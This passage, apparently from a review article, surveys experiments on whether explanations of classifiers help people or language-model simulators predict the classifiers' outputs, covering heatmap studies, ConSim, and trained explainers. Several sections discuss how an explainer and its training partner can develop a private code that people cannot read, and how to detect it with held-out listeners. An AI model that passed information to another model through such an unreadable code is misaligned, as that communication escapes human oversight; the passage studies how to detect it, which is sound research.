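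Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried three kinds of explanation: a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without naming them; a map of the parts of the picture and question that the model attended to; and Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that contributed most to an answer. None made a statistically significant difference, whether workers saw them throughout, only in training, which included feedback, or only in the test, which did not.

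The Grad-CAM maps contained some information about the model's failures. A small neural network that received the question and the map predicted them with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent when it received the question and ordinary image features. The network had far more training examples than the workers, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn against comparing the two. Still, a listener that trains on many explanations can use patterns that a person doesn't notice in 50 pictures. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

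Colin and colleagues found much larger effects in a study of 1,150 online workers. Participants studied five pictures with the classifier's outputs, predicted its outputs on seven new ones, and repeated this twice with new pictures. Those in the explanation groups saw heatmaps of the important regions while studying but not while predicting. Everyone could look back at the examples they had studied, so memory mattered less. Each person saw only one kind of explanation, and each group had about 30 people.

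The experiments used three tasks. In the first, a classifier was supposed to tell huskies from wolves but relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves into two plant families, which is hard for people without training. In the third, a classifier of everyday images often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the first and third tasks, the classifier was wrong on half of the pictures. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the three rounds.

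| | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Saliency | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |

With Grad-CAM, people did 21 points better on huskies and wolves than without explanations, and most of the gain came within the first five pictures. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also gave significant gains on this task. For leaves, saliency, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients gave significant gains of between 8 and 10 points. No method helped with the foxes. The unrelated heatmaps had little effect on any task, which makes it unlikely that the successful heatmaps worked just by making people pay more attention.

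Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. If a heatmap highlights the snow behind a wolf, the viewer can tell that the classifier relies on snow. If it highlights an ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier is responding to how pointed the ear is or how narrow. In support of this, they found that heatmaps were less useful on tasks where the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. The account is plausible, but it depends heavily on a comparison of three tasks that also differ in many other ways.

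Faithfulness, by one common automatic measure, did not appear to explain the differences. The measure is how far the classifier's score falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Methods that did well on it were no more useful to people, and possibly less so.

### The experiments of 2026

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested explanations that GPT-4, a 2023 model, wrote for its own answers to yes-or-no questions requiring some reasoning about facts. Twenty-eight student volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a changed version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

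Accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, or 14 more correct answers out of 700. Hong and Roth say that explanations consistently improve predictions, but they give no margin or significance test for this gain. If explanations changed people's answers as often as they did for the three listeners in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, who also wrote the paper, the 95 percent margin would be about 4 points either way, so a gain of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Participants' confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

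The gain from explanations depended on how the researchers had changed the question, though with only 100 answers per type the differences may be noise. Explanations raised accuracy most, by 6 points, when the researchers added facts to the question. They did not change accuracy on questions written by the language model Llama, and they lowered it by 2 points on those written by GPT-3.5. Accuracy was lowest on questions that reversed an assumption, such as "If global sea level were 4,000 meters higher, would…". On these, people were right 36 percent of the time without explanations and 40 percent with them. Both figures are below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so people had the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would react, and the explanations did little to correct it.

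Participants' comments show that they predicted well when an explanation stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. For example, one participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also used language models as judges in place of people, and explanations raised the models' measured accuracy far more than people's. Averaged over all the conditions, the gain was about 31 points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. But the judges could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose. In one typical condition, the weaker judge's accuracy rose from 48 to 81 percent after it saw the explanations, mostly because it answered more often. The share of questions it answered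 rose from 57 to 91 percent, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84 to 88 percent. The judges gave the same answer as people on only about 60 percent of the items that both had answered.

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 200 participants looked at artificial, meaningless curves. Each curve was a random wiggle with either a peak or a valley added somewhere, and a simulated classifier labelled it A for an added peak and B for an added valley. The wiggles had peaks and valleys of their own, so participants needed a heatmap to know which one determined the label. The heatmap showed only its position, so they had to look at the curve to see whether it was a peak or a valley.

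Because the researchers knew exactly what determined each output, they could control how correct the explanations were. They shifted the heatmap sideways so that 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of it covered the right part of the curve. Each participant saw heatmaps at only one of these four levels, on 20 training curves with feedback and 20 test curves without. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

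| Overlap with the right region | Average accuracy | Difference from 100% overlap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | |
| 85% | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) |
| 70% | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) |
| 55% | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) |

This is good evidence that people's predictions can depend on whether an explanation is correct. It seems to conflict with Colin and colleagues' finding about faithfulness, but the methods they compared also differed in appearance and complexity, while Baer and colleagues changed only the position of the heatmap. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it doesn't give a simulation gain. But people with the least correct heatmaps did hardly better than chance, which suggests that people without heatmaps would have done badly too.

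Accuracy varied widely between people. With fully correct heatmaps, some participants were right almost every time and others did no better than guessing. With 70 or 55 percent overlap, nobody scored above 75 percent. Baer and colleagues also asked participants what pattern the classifier used. Of the 51 people who had seen fully correct heatmaps, only 14 named the peaks and valleys, and 31 named something else, such as the overall trend. Some who named the wrong pattern still predicted the outputs accurately. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only in the group with fully correct heatmaps, so people with poor explanations couldn't tell how little they had learned.

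*Rules or Weights?* (2026) compares two ways of presenting an explanation, with 340 participants. An AI system sorted wines or mushrooms into two types using measurements such as alcohol content or height. One group saw a small decision tree, a set of rules such as "if alcohol is above 11, go right". Another saw a weight for each measurement, and a third saw a mixture of trees and weights. Both kinds of explanation agreed with the AI on 90 percent of the items. Participants made 40 predictions, some with the explanation in view and some without.

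People predicted more accurately when they could see the tree. Their accuracy on mushrooms was 78.7 percent with the tree in view and 63.9 percent without it, and on wines it was 74.8 and 63.9 percent. Seeing the weights made no significant difference. The same people saw the explanation on other trials, so the trials without it aren't a true baseline, and these differences measure the benefit of having the explanation at hand. Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90 percent.

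Participants then had to change one measurement so that the AI would give the other output. On wines, those who had learned from weights succeeded 43.6 percent of the time, compared with 26.8 percent for those who had learned from rules. The two groups did not differ significantly on mushrooms. On wines, the weights group had also predicted the AI's outputs better when no explanation was shown, getting 72.3 percent right compared with 63.9 percent for the rules group.

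### When explanations help

What people already know about a task lets them guess the classifier's output without help, which leaves less for the explanation to add, but it also lets them make sense of the explanation. With huskies and wolves, people's knowledge misled them because they naturally looked at the animal. Once a heatmap showed them the snow, they could look for it in the next picture. Arora and colleagues' classifiers relied on associations that people would not expect. In one review, the highlights suggested that "my" and "family" counted towards "fake". A reader can see the highlighted words but can't tell what else in a review would count in the same way.

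The word-cloud test of Treviso and Martins fits this account. People saw only the explainer's words, not the review, and they predicted the classifier's label very well when these were ordinary words of praise or criticism.

In some studies, people could score so high without explanations that explanations had little room to help. In Hong and Roth's experiment, people were right 82 percent of the time without explanations when the new question only replaced a word like "all" with "some", and explanations added 2 percentage points. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a human test on beer reviews and news articles in which the models were right on 80 to 90 percent of the chosen items. Anyone who could tell what a news article was about would have scored nearly as high without an explanation. But high scores without explanations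 can't account for most of the null results. Without explanations, people were right only 53 to 57 percent of the time on hotel reviews and 60 percent on foxes.

The format of the explanation matters more. People have to apply an explanation in their heads, and a decision tree takes only two or three comparisons, while a list of weights takes multiplication and addition. Participants in *Rules or Weights?* avoided the arithmetic by looking only at the largest weights, or by remembering only whether each weight was positive or negative. According to Arora and colleagues, an earlier study of property prices found that people could simulate a linear model with two features but not one with eight, and a whole review has far more word weights than that.

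More time with the explanations doesn't reliably help. Workers who saw Grad-CAM heatmaps did well after five pictures, and in Baer and colleagues' experiment the group with fully correct heatmaps was reliably above chance after seven curves, while Arora and colleagues' participants still couldn't predict the classifiers after an hour and a half. Memory is a more serious limitation, at least for rules. In *Rules or Weights?*, one participant recalled a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56, and accuracy fell by 11 to 15 points when participants couldn't see the tree.

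### Weak explanations or weak experiments?

The null results are arguably the fault of the experiments, most of which were too small to detect the gain that a decent explanation might produce. Hase and Bansal's margins of error are between 8 and 13 points, so they would usually have missed a true gain of 5 points, and they urge caution about their results. Baer and colleagues put 50 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an 8.6-point difference. They still couldn't tell whether a heatmap with 85 percent overlap was worse than a perfect one, partly because people's scores varied more than expected.

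The participants may also be a problem. Many are online workers who are new to the task and eager to finish. *Rules or Weights?* excluded 300 people who failed questions about the interface and the explanations, almost as many as it kept. Averages over a mixed group can hide a large benefit for the few who understand the explanations, as the results for fully correct heatmaps show. A developer who works with the same classifier every day might benefit much more from an explanation than any of these participants did.

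But several of the null results come from experiments that detected other effects. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' workers gained nothing measurable from explanations, but they improved by 30 points on exact answers with feedback, so they were paying attention and the test could measure what they learned. Colin and colleagues used the same procedure and the same number of people for foxes as for huskies and wolves. In Arora and colleagues' study, the student's word list made people much better at changing BERT's output, but LIME's highlights did not, even though the sessions were the same length.

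The small studies' margins of error still rule out large gains. Arora and colleagues' interval for the effect of showing people the logistic regression's weights excludes an improvement of more than 7 points, even though that group had the true weights and could query the classifier with instant results. An explanation that needs better conditions than these will not help most users.

The reply is convincing for large gains and for ordinary users. It doesn't show that the explanations were useless, because almost every null result here is compatible with a gain of 3 or 4 points, and none of the studies tested people who knew the classifier well. Future experiments could separate the two possibilities with the same kind of control that distinguishes a weak listener from a private code, in this case a group that receives something known to help, such as feedback or a short rule that the researchers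 have checked against the classifier.

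## Language models in place of human subjects

Most of the experiments on people were too small to detect a gain of 3 or 4 points. Language models are cheap enough to remove that limit. In one experiment, a small commercial model made nearly half a million predictions of classifiers' outputs for about $7. If models used explanations as people do, experiments on them could settle questions that the human experiments leave open. But a language model can usually do the classifier's task itself, so it may predict the output correctly without learning anything from the explanation.

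### The ConSim protocol

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, ran that experiment to compare methods of explaining text classifiers. Their LLM simulator, the language model that takes the place of a human subject, receives a prompt with three parts:

1. A description of the task and the names of the classes, such as ten occupations for a set of short biographies. Some versions add an explanation of the classifier as a whole.
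2. Twenty texts with the classifier's output for each. Some versions also explain the individual outputs.
3. Twenty new texts without outputs or explanations. The simulator has to name the classifier's output for each.

The score is the share of new texts on which the simulator's answer matches the classifier's output. The third part leaves out explanations to prevent label leakage. Hase and Bansal's forward test used the same design with people, but over a session instead of in a prompt. In both tests, the classifier was wrong on half of the texts.

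The explanations describe concepts. Each concept is a direction in the classifier's activations, meaning a particular combination of the numbers in its last internal layer. The prompt represents each concept by the five words that activate it most, and marks how strongly it counts for or against each class. In the sample prompt, one concept that counts towards "dentist" has the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth". Another has "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". The second concept would be hard to guess and could help someone predict the classifier's mistakes. But one of the new biographies in the prompt is about a doctor at a dental clinic in Rajdanga, and anyone would answer "dentist" without knowing about either concept.

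Poché and colleagues tested five ways of finding concepts, along with two baselines. They treated each combination of dataset, classifier and other settings as a voter that ranks the methods by score, and then counted how many pairwise contests each method won. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, the overall ranking was:

| Method | How it finds concepts | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) | Builds each activation by adding up parts, never subtracting | 1 |
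| Sparse autoencoder | Trains a small network to rebuild each activation from a few directions | 2 (tie) |
| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Looks for directions that vary independently | 2 (tie) |
| Single neurons (baseline) | Treats each number in the activation as a concept | 4 |
| No explanation (baseline) | | 5 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Finds the directions in which activations vary most | 6 |
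| Singular value decomposition (SVD) | Similar to PCA, but doesn't subtract the average activation first | 7 |

Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 also ranked NMF first on a smaller set of experiments. All three simulators ranked single neurons above ICA on that set, so the middle of the ranking is less stable than the top.

The ranking combines two kinds of prompt that gave very different results. When the prompt used the real names of the classes, explanations made no detectable difference to GPT-4o-mini's scores. They clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0". *ConSim* suggests that, given the real names, the simulator was taking a shortcut by classifying the texts itself.

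### High scores without any explanation

In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues repeated the experiment on six datasets to examine this shortcut. Four open models served as simulators: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides concepts, they tested rationales (short written justifications produced by a language model) and word highlights from LIME. Their ranking of concept methods broadly agreed with the original, with PCA and SVD again near the bottom.

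The most revealing prompt gave the simulator only the task description and the class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. The simulator still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

The classifier was wrong on half of the texts, which makes 0.7 a surprisingly high score. Let $a$ be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and $b$ the share of its errors that the simulator matches. Then

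$$\text{score} = \frac{a + b}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = 2 \times 0.7 - a \;\geq\; 1.4 - 1 = 0.4$$

because $a$ can't be more than 1. With 100 texts, the simulator needs 70 matches. At most 50 can come from the texts the classifier got right, so at least 20 must come from the 50 it got wrong. If the simulator always gave the correct label, it would score only 0.5. (The researchers balanced each set of 40 texts before splitting it into examples and test items, so the balance holds on average but not in every test.)

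The simulator can match 40 percent of the errors without information about the classifier because the two models make many of the same mistakes. For the biographies, Poché and colleagues chose groups of three occupations that the classifier tended to confuse, such as dentist, physician and surgeon. A surgeon's biography that mentions only a hospital and a medical degree could lead any reader to answer "physician". Some of the dataset's labels may also be wrong, in which case two competent models will both give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

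The same behaviour led to a low score on the IMDB film reviews, where simulators matched the classifier on only 45 to 53 percent of the reviews, whatever the prompt contained. Simulators with no examples agreed with the dataset's labels on more than 90 percent, so they were evidently judging the reviews for themselves. The score was lower than on the biographies because this classifier made errors that a capable reader wouldn't make. A simulator's score without explanations therefore depends heavily on how closely the classifier's mistakes resemble those of a capable reader.

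Explanations changed the scores very little. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, concepts typically added one to three points. LIME's highlights gave a significant gain only for Qwen, and rationales didn't reliably help any of the three. Llama, the weakest at matching the classifier, did worse with explanations than without them. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 also agreed with one another on about 85 percent of individual predictions. Across all the simulators, any two kinds of prompt led to the same answer 77 to 90 percent of the time on average.

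A misleading explanation did not visibly lower the average score. For the group of dentists, physicians and surgeons, the sparse autoencoder used words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" to describe a concept that supports "dentist". SVD's main concept for "dentist" had the words "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", and counted against that class. The average score was 0.712 with either method.

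Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators' predictions depend mainly on what they already know about the task, but don't claim to have shown that the simulators ignore the explanations. When two prompts lead to the same answer 85 percent of the time, explanations may account for some of the 15 percent that differ. If explanations corrected 8 percent of the answers and made another 6 percent wrong, the score would rise by only 2 points. Explanations also helped most on GoEmotions, a set of online comments with labels as similar as "anger" and "annoyance", where the simulators had more trouble doing the task themselves.

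The simulators were also fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and they answered without reasoning first. Larger models might use explanations better, but they would also classify the texts better, so they might not rely on explanations more.

Small gains can still produce a consistent ranking. The sparse autoencoder beat each of the other concept methods in 60 to 66 percent of comparisons when class names were visible, but its average advantage was under 2 points. LIME came first among ten highlighting methods by at most 0.4 points, and none of the differences between those methods was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Checking a gain of 2 points on people would require about 5,300 items, by the same estimate that gave 840 for a gain of 5 points.

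The sample prompt in *ConSim* begins "You are a classifier" and requests the class of each text without mentioning another classifier to imitate, so the simulators may have misunderstood the task. Poché and colleagues therefore tried a prompt that told the simulator to reproduce another classifier's output even where it would disagree, but this generally lowered the scores.

### Hiding the names of the classes

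To prevent the shortcut, ConSim anonymises the classes, so "Surgeon" becomes "Class_0" throughout the examples and answers. The simulator can still identify a biography as a surgeon's, but without examples or explanations it can only guess the label.

The examples in the prompt are of limited help because the classifier is wrong on half of them. In a task with two classes, positive and negative reviews, about half of the positive reviews are labeled "Class_0" and half "Class_1", and the same is true of the negative ones. The examples therefore give almost no evidence about which label means positive. An explanation that links "Class_1" to words like "excellent" provides that evidence.

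To test how much hiding the class names matters, Poché and colleagues invented a deliberately empty explanation, classes-as-concepts, in which every concept is just the name of a class. With visible names, the explanation links the output "surgeon" to the concept "surgeon", which is useless, and the score differed by only 0.002 from the score without explanations. With anonymous labels, it links "Class_0" to "surgeon".

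In the anonymised experiments with Qwen, classes-as-concepts, a list of the class names, scored 0.138 higher than no explanation. It also scored 0.022 higher than the best real method, the sparse autoencoder, whose own gain was therefore about 0.116. The sparse autoencoder's concepts may contain real information about the classifier, but the score is not evidence that they do, since words like "dentistry" and "teeth" also reveal which label means dentist.

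The anonymous labels, like the signals in a Lewis game, could stand for anything until their meanings are fixed. Here the explanation reveals which class each label stands for, so the simulator goes back to classifying the texts itself. Synonyms and related words would reveal the same thing even if the class names were removed from the explanations.

Poché and colleagues recommend including classes-as-concepts, or a similar baseline, whenever the labels are anonymous. They also recommend testing on many of the classifier's errors and running enough repetitions to report effect sizes as well as significance. They recommend using several simulators, preferably capable ones, and reporting the results for each separately. They suggest choosing tasks that are new or difficult enough that a simulator can't easily solve them from prior knowledge.

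The last recommendation is probably the most important. These experiments already included as many errors as correct outputs, yet the simulators scored above 0.7 without any information about the classifier. Baer and colleagues' meaningless curves are a good model for a harder test, because nobody could know in advance that a peak meant A and a valley meant B.

### Do models predict what people predict?

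Even a simulator that uses explanations might use them differently from a person. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* includes an early attempt to check this. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered questions and explained their answers. Annotators read a question, answer and explanation, then judged whether the explanation logically entailed an answer to related questions and inferred what the model would say.

For example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to say pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it isn't. On questions like these from the StrategyQA dataset, the answers inferred from the explanations matched the models' actual answers about 80 percent of the time. The method could detect bad explanations, since the figure fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent when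 the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen.

The researchers then had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do the annotators' job and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. In the second task, the model was given pairs of replies to online posts and had to pick the reply that people preferred.

| Task | Two people | GPT-3.5 and a person | GPT-4 and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 0.504 | 0.339 | 0.486 |
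| Preferred replies | 0.265 | 0.058 | 0.296 |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, and the researchers used it in place of people for the second task. This was encouraging for a 2023 model, but people agreed so little on the preferred replies that matching their level of agreement there isn't much of an achievement. The comparison also covers only predictions made with an explanation. To measure a simulation gain, a simulator has to resemble people both with and without the explanation.

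The more recent evidence on gains is discouraging. In Hong and Roth's January 2026 study, explanations raised the LLM judges' measured accuracy far more than people's, partly because only the judges could decline to answer. *ConSim* cites a 2024 workshop paper in which conclusions from simulated users tended to correlate with those from human studies, but acknowledges that there is "no actual proof" that people would rank its methods the same way.

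*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also uses a model in place of people. It justifies this by citing an established correlation between simulation scores and people's ratings of how useful explanations are. That correlation is limited support, because Hase and Bansal found that people's ratings didn't reliably predict whether an explanation had helped them. No comparison so far has shown that a simulator reproduces the gains people get from explanations, which it would need to do to replace human subjects.

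### Highlights against written reasoning

The choice of simulator and what it is shown can also change which explanations look good. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, from June 2026, compares two sources of explanation for models that answer questions about a passage. One is feature attribution, which finds the parts of the passage that most affected the answer. The researchers turned these into text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by a quotation. The other is the model's own account, written either as reasoning before the answer or as a justification after it.

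GPT-5-mini was the simulator and predicted the model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The table shows the simulation gain in exact matches, in percentage points, across 1,204 question pairs.

| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Most important sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
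| The same evidence, rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's justification after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's reasoning before answering | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

These gains are much larger than those in the ConSim experiments. For Llama, the reasoning changed 332 predictions from wrong to right and 43 from right to wrong, so the 95 percent margin on its gain is only about 3 points.

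But the gains may not mean that the simulator learned much about how the models behave. The prompt in the paper's appendix gives the simulator both questions, the model's first answer and the explanation, but not the passage, so a quoted sentence helps simply by showing it some of the text that the second question is about. Randomly chosen sentences also helped, adding about 4.5 points for Llama. Sentences chosen by attribution added much more, so the choice of sentence did matter.

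This could also explain why rewriting the evidence nearly eliminated its benefit. One quoted sentence mentions that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The more fluent version keeps only the patent, which was the answer to the first question, so it would be less useful than the original to anyone asked about 1804.

Another experiment tested how much of the gain was specific to the model that wrote the reasoning. The researchers gave the simulator Llama's reasoning but asked it to predict the answers of the other two models. The average gain was 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 when it predicted Llama's own answers, so about three-quarters of the benefit carried over. The paper concludes that most of the gain came from information about the task, and a smaller part from signals specific to the model.

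The advantage of reasoning over later justification is a new finding. The 2023 study found no clear difference between them. In Hong and Roth's tests with LLM judges, the average gains with the weaker judge were 30.2 points for reasoning and 31.5 for justifications. With the stronger judge, they were 14.9 and 15.6. Those studies used general-knowledge questions, with no hidden passage that the reasoning could reveal.

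When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5-mini as the simulator for Llama, reasoning still produced the largest gain, 17.9 points. The gain from quoting the most important sentence fell from 16.9 points to 3.9. With that sentence in the prompt, the two simulators gave exactly the same answer only 29 percent of the time, although free-form answers can differ in wording. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* does not establish how closely either simulator resembles people.

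### When a simulator counts as a held-out listener

An LLM simulator can serve as the held-out listener in a test for a private code only if it shares neither the explainer's training nor its base model, the pretrained model the explainer was built from. A simulator that shares only the base model could still have inherited some of the associations that the code developed from.

Suppose an explainer built on model A sends the word "film" for positive reviews. Model A weakly associated "film" with praise after its original training, and joint training strengthened that association in the explainer and its partner. A fresh copy of model A was not trained on the explainer's messages, but it has the same weak association and guesses the output correctly 80 percent of the time. A model with a different base is correct 52 percent of the time, and people are correct 50 percent of the time. A researcher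 who tested only the fresh copy would conclude that most of the messages are readable.

There is hardly any direct evidence on how often this happens. Poché and colleagues compared rationales from Qwen3.5-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, using the larger Qwen3.5-9B as the simulator. The simulator scored only 0.0017 higher with rationales from its own family (p = 0.38). They acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair to Llama, but consider the difference too small to matter. The result suggests that sharing a family gives no large automatic advantage. But rationales didn't improve this simulator's score at all, so a shared family had no benefit to increase. Neither model had trained with a listener, so there was also no reason to expect either to use a code.

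The 2023 study offers an indirect comparison. In the task on preferred replies, GPT-4 simulated readers of explanations by GPT-3.5 and by GPT-4 itself. Its inferences matched the explained model's answers 6.5 points more often for its own explanations than for GPT-3.5's. People doing the StrategyQA task also did better with GPT-4's explanations, by 5.5 points, so the gap may not be due to favouritism. Because the tasks differ, the comparison can't rule out that GPT-4 has an advantage when reading its own explanations, but it shows no sign of a large one.

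When a model explains its own answers, as GPT-4 did, a copy of it can also predict the model's answer to a new question by answering the question itself, without relying on any code in the explanation. Measuring the copy's score without explanations would reveal this, but the 2023 study did not include that baseline.

Using simulators from several model families is safer than using one, but their agreement shouldn't count as separate confirmations because they aren't fully independent. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 come from different companies but agreed on about 85 percent of predictions, mostly because they could all do the task.

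ConSim's format can't reveal a code that only names the output, because it gives no explanations for the new texts. A direct test of the family effect would give the explainer's messages, along with control messages that people can read, to two simulators, only one of which shares the explainer's base model. In the example with model A, the fresh copy scores 28 points higher than the outsider on the explainer's messages. If it scored only 2 points higher on the controls, general ability couldn't explain the other 26 points, and the likely reason would be a code that depends on the shared base model.

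## Training explanations for listeners other than the partner

A developer who finds a private code can retrain the explainer for a different listener, such as a student that learns from the explanations, a frozen language model, or a network fitted to people's decisions. Researchers have tried all three since 2022. A listener that supplies the training signal is no longer held out, so the developer needs another one for testing.

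### Teaching a student

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) proposed scoring explanations by how much they help a student model learn to imitate the classifier. The student receives the explanations during training but not during testing. An explanation that only names the classifier's output doesn't help, because the student already has those outputs during training. The rankings of explanation methods showed moderate or high agreement across students with different architectures.

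Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Scaffold*, turned this measure into a training objective. It has two levels. Let $C$ be the classifier, $S_\theta$ a student with weights $\theta$, and $E_\phi$ an explainer with parameters $\phi$. The student learns by

$$\theta^*(\phi) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{training}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_\theta(x), C(x)) + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}(e_\theta(x), E_\phi(x))\big]$$

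and the explainer learns by

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{new}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(S_{\theta^*(\phi)}(x), C(x))\big]$$

The first loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}$, penalizes the student for disagreeing with the classifier. The second, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{expl}}$, penalizes the student when its explanation $e_\theta(x)$, such as the words it attends to, differs from the explainer's, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. The outer level then adjusts the explainer so that a student trained with its explanations agrees with the classifier on new inputs that come without explanations.

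The "film" and "movie" code would not be rewarded under this objective, since the student gets no message at test time. But the objective rewards whatever helps this kind of student learn, even if a person couldn't learn from it. Students trained on these explanations imitated the classifiers better than students trained on earlier kinds. Fernandes and colleagues also used human annotations and a user study, and found that the learned explanations were closer to how people would explain the decisions. People were held-out listeners here, but resemblance to human explanations is evidence of plausibility. It doesn't show that people who studied the explanations could predict the classifier better.

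### Choosing words for an audience

In *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an explainer to describe pictures to a listener that can't see them. The listener has to name the class an image classifier chose. Each message is a short list of claims from a fixed vocabulary, each marked true or false, such as "black wing (yes)".

The approach comes from the rational speech act theory of conversation, in which speakers choose words by working out what a listener would infer. Suppose one friend has glasses and a hat, another has only glasses, and a third has neither. "My friend with glasses" identifies the second friend, because a speaker who meant the first would have mentioned the hat.

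In training, the score of a message $m$ about an image $x$ is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{n_{\text{yes}} + \gamma\, n_{\text{no}}}{n} + \alpha \log p_L(\hat{y} \mid m)$$

The first part measures fidelity to the image. Of the $n$ claims in the message, $n_{\text{yes}}$ correctly say that a feature is present and $n_{\text{no}}$ correctly say that one is absent. The second part is the log-probability that the listener assigns to the classifier's output $\hat{y}$. Teneggi and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.4 and $\alpha$ to 0.2. They call the explainer pragmatic if $\alpha$ is above zero and literal if $\alpha$ is zero, which leaves out the listener's part.

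The explainer proposes four messages for each image. Ranking these by score gives six pairs of a better and a worse message, and direct preference optimization trains the explainer to make the better message in each pair more likely. The listener then trains on the new messages, and the cycle repeats. Training the explainer requires only the pairs, so a developer could collect them from people. In these experiments, though, the rankings came from the annotations and a listener network that trained alongside the explainer, so the network was still the explainer's partner.

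The fidelity term discourages false claims, but an explainer and its partner could still build a code from true ones. In the bird dataset, a typical picture has about 30 of the 312 listed features and a message has room for six claims, so there are nearly 600,000 ways to pick six features that are present. The pair could agree that one particular selection means "goldfinch", even if every claim in it also fits other birds. Some results suggest that something like this happened. The pragmatic explainer's messages for different pictures of the same species were more alike than the annotations of those pictures, and Teneggi and colleagues suggest that the pair may cooperate by finding a constant explanation for each label. On chest X-rays, the pragmatic explainer's claims were also less accurate than the literal explainer's.

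With 200 bird species to choose from, the pragmatic explainer's partner matched the classifier 53 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for the literal explainer's partner. Forty people then read messages from five explainers and picked one of five species. The explainers included a random one and a third version of Teneggi and colleagues' explainer. This version was also pragmatic, but it was trained with a simulated listener that preferred claims about the head, colour and patterns, because Teneggi and colleagues assumed that most people find bills, tails and shapes hard to judge. Overall, people did better with the pragmatic explainers, especially this third version.

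The study by Teneggi and colleagues can't support their claim that "good accuracy of listener models implies good accuracy of human listeners". They picked the five species in order of the pragmatic listener models' accuracy, while also balancing distinctive and shared traits, but testing whether a model's accuracy predicts people's also requires species on which the model does badly. Picking the model's best species probably makes people's scores higher than they would be on an average bird, and it gives the pragmatic explainers an advantage over their rivals, whose own best species may have been different.

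The results for single species suggest that a model's accuracy with an explainer's messages only loosely predicts people's accuracy. The partner identified the American goldfinch every time, but people reading the pragmatic explainer's messages did so only 52 percent of the time, even though they had five options and the partner had 200. The example message for the goldfinch mentions a yellow belly and a black eye, so people can mistake the bird for a Wilson's warbler. The third explainer added the black wings and black forehead, and people reached 79 percent. But on the Wilson's warbler itself, the third explainer scored 36 percent and the ordinary pragmatic one 60, because claims about the bill turned out to be useful, contrary to the third explainer's built-in assumption about what people can use. Each of these human scores comes from about 32 answers, so the margin of error is around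 17 points.

### A simulator's accuracy as the reward

A frozen simulator can't adapt to the explainer. If the explainer swaps "excellent" and "dreadful", the simulator still interprets them by their usual English meanings, so the reward falls. The reconstruction loss allowed either code because it scored them equally.

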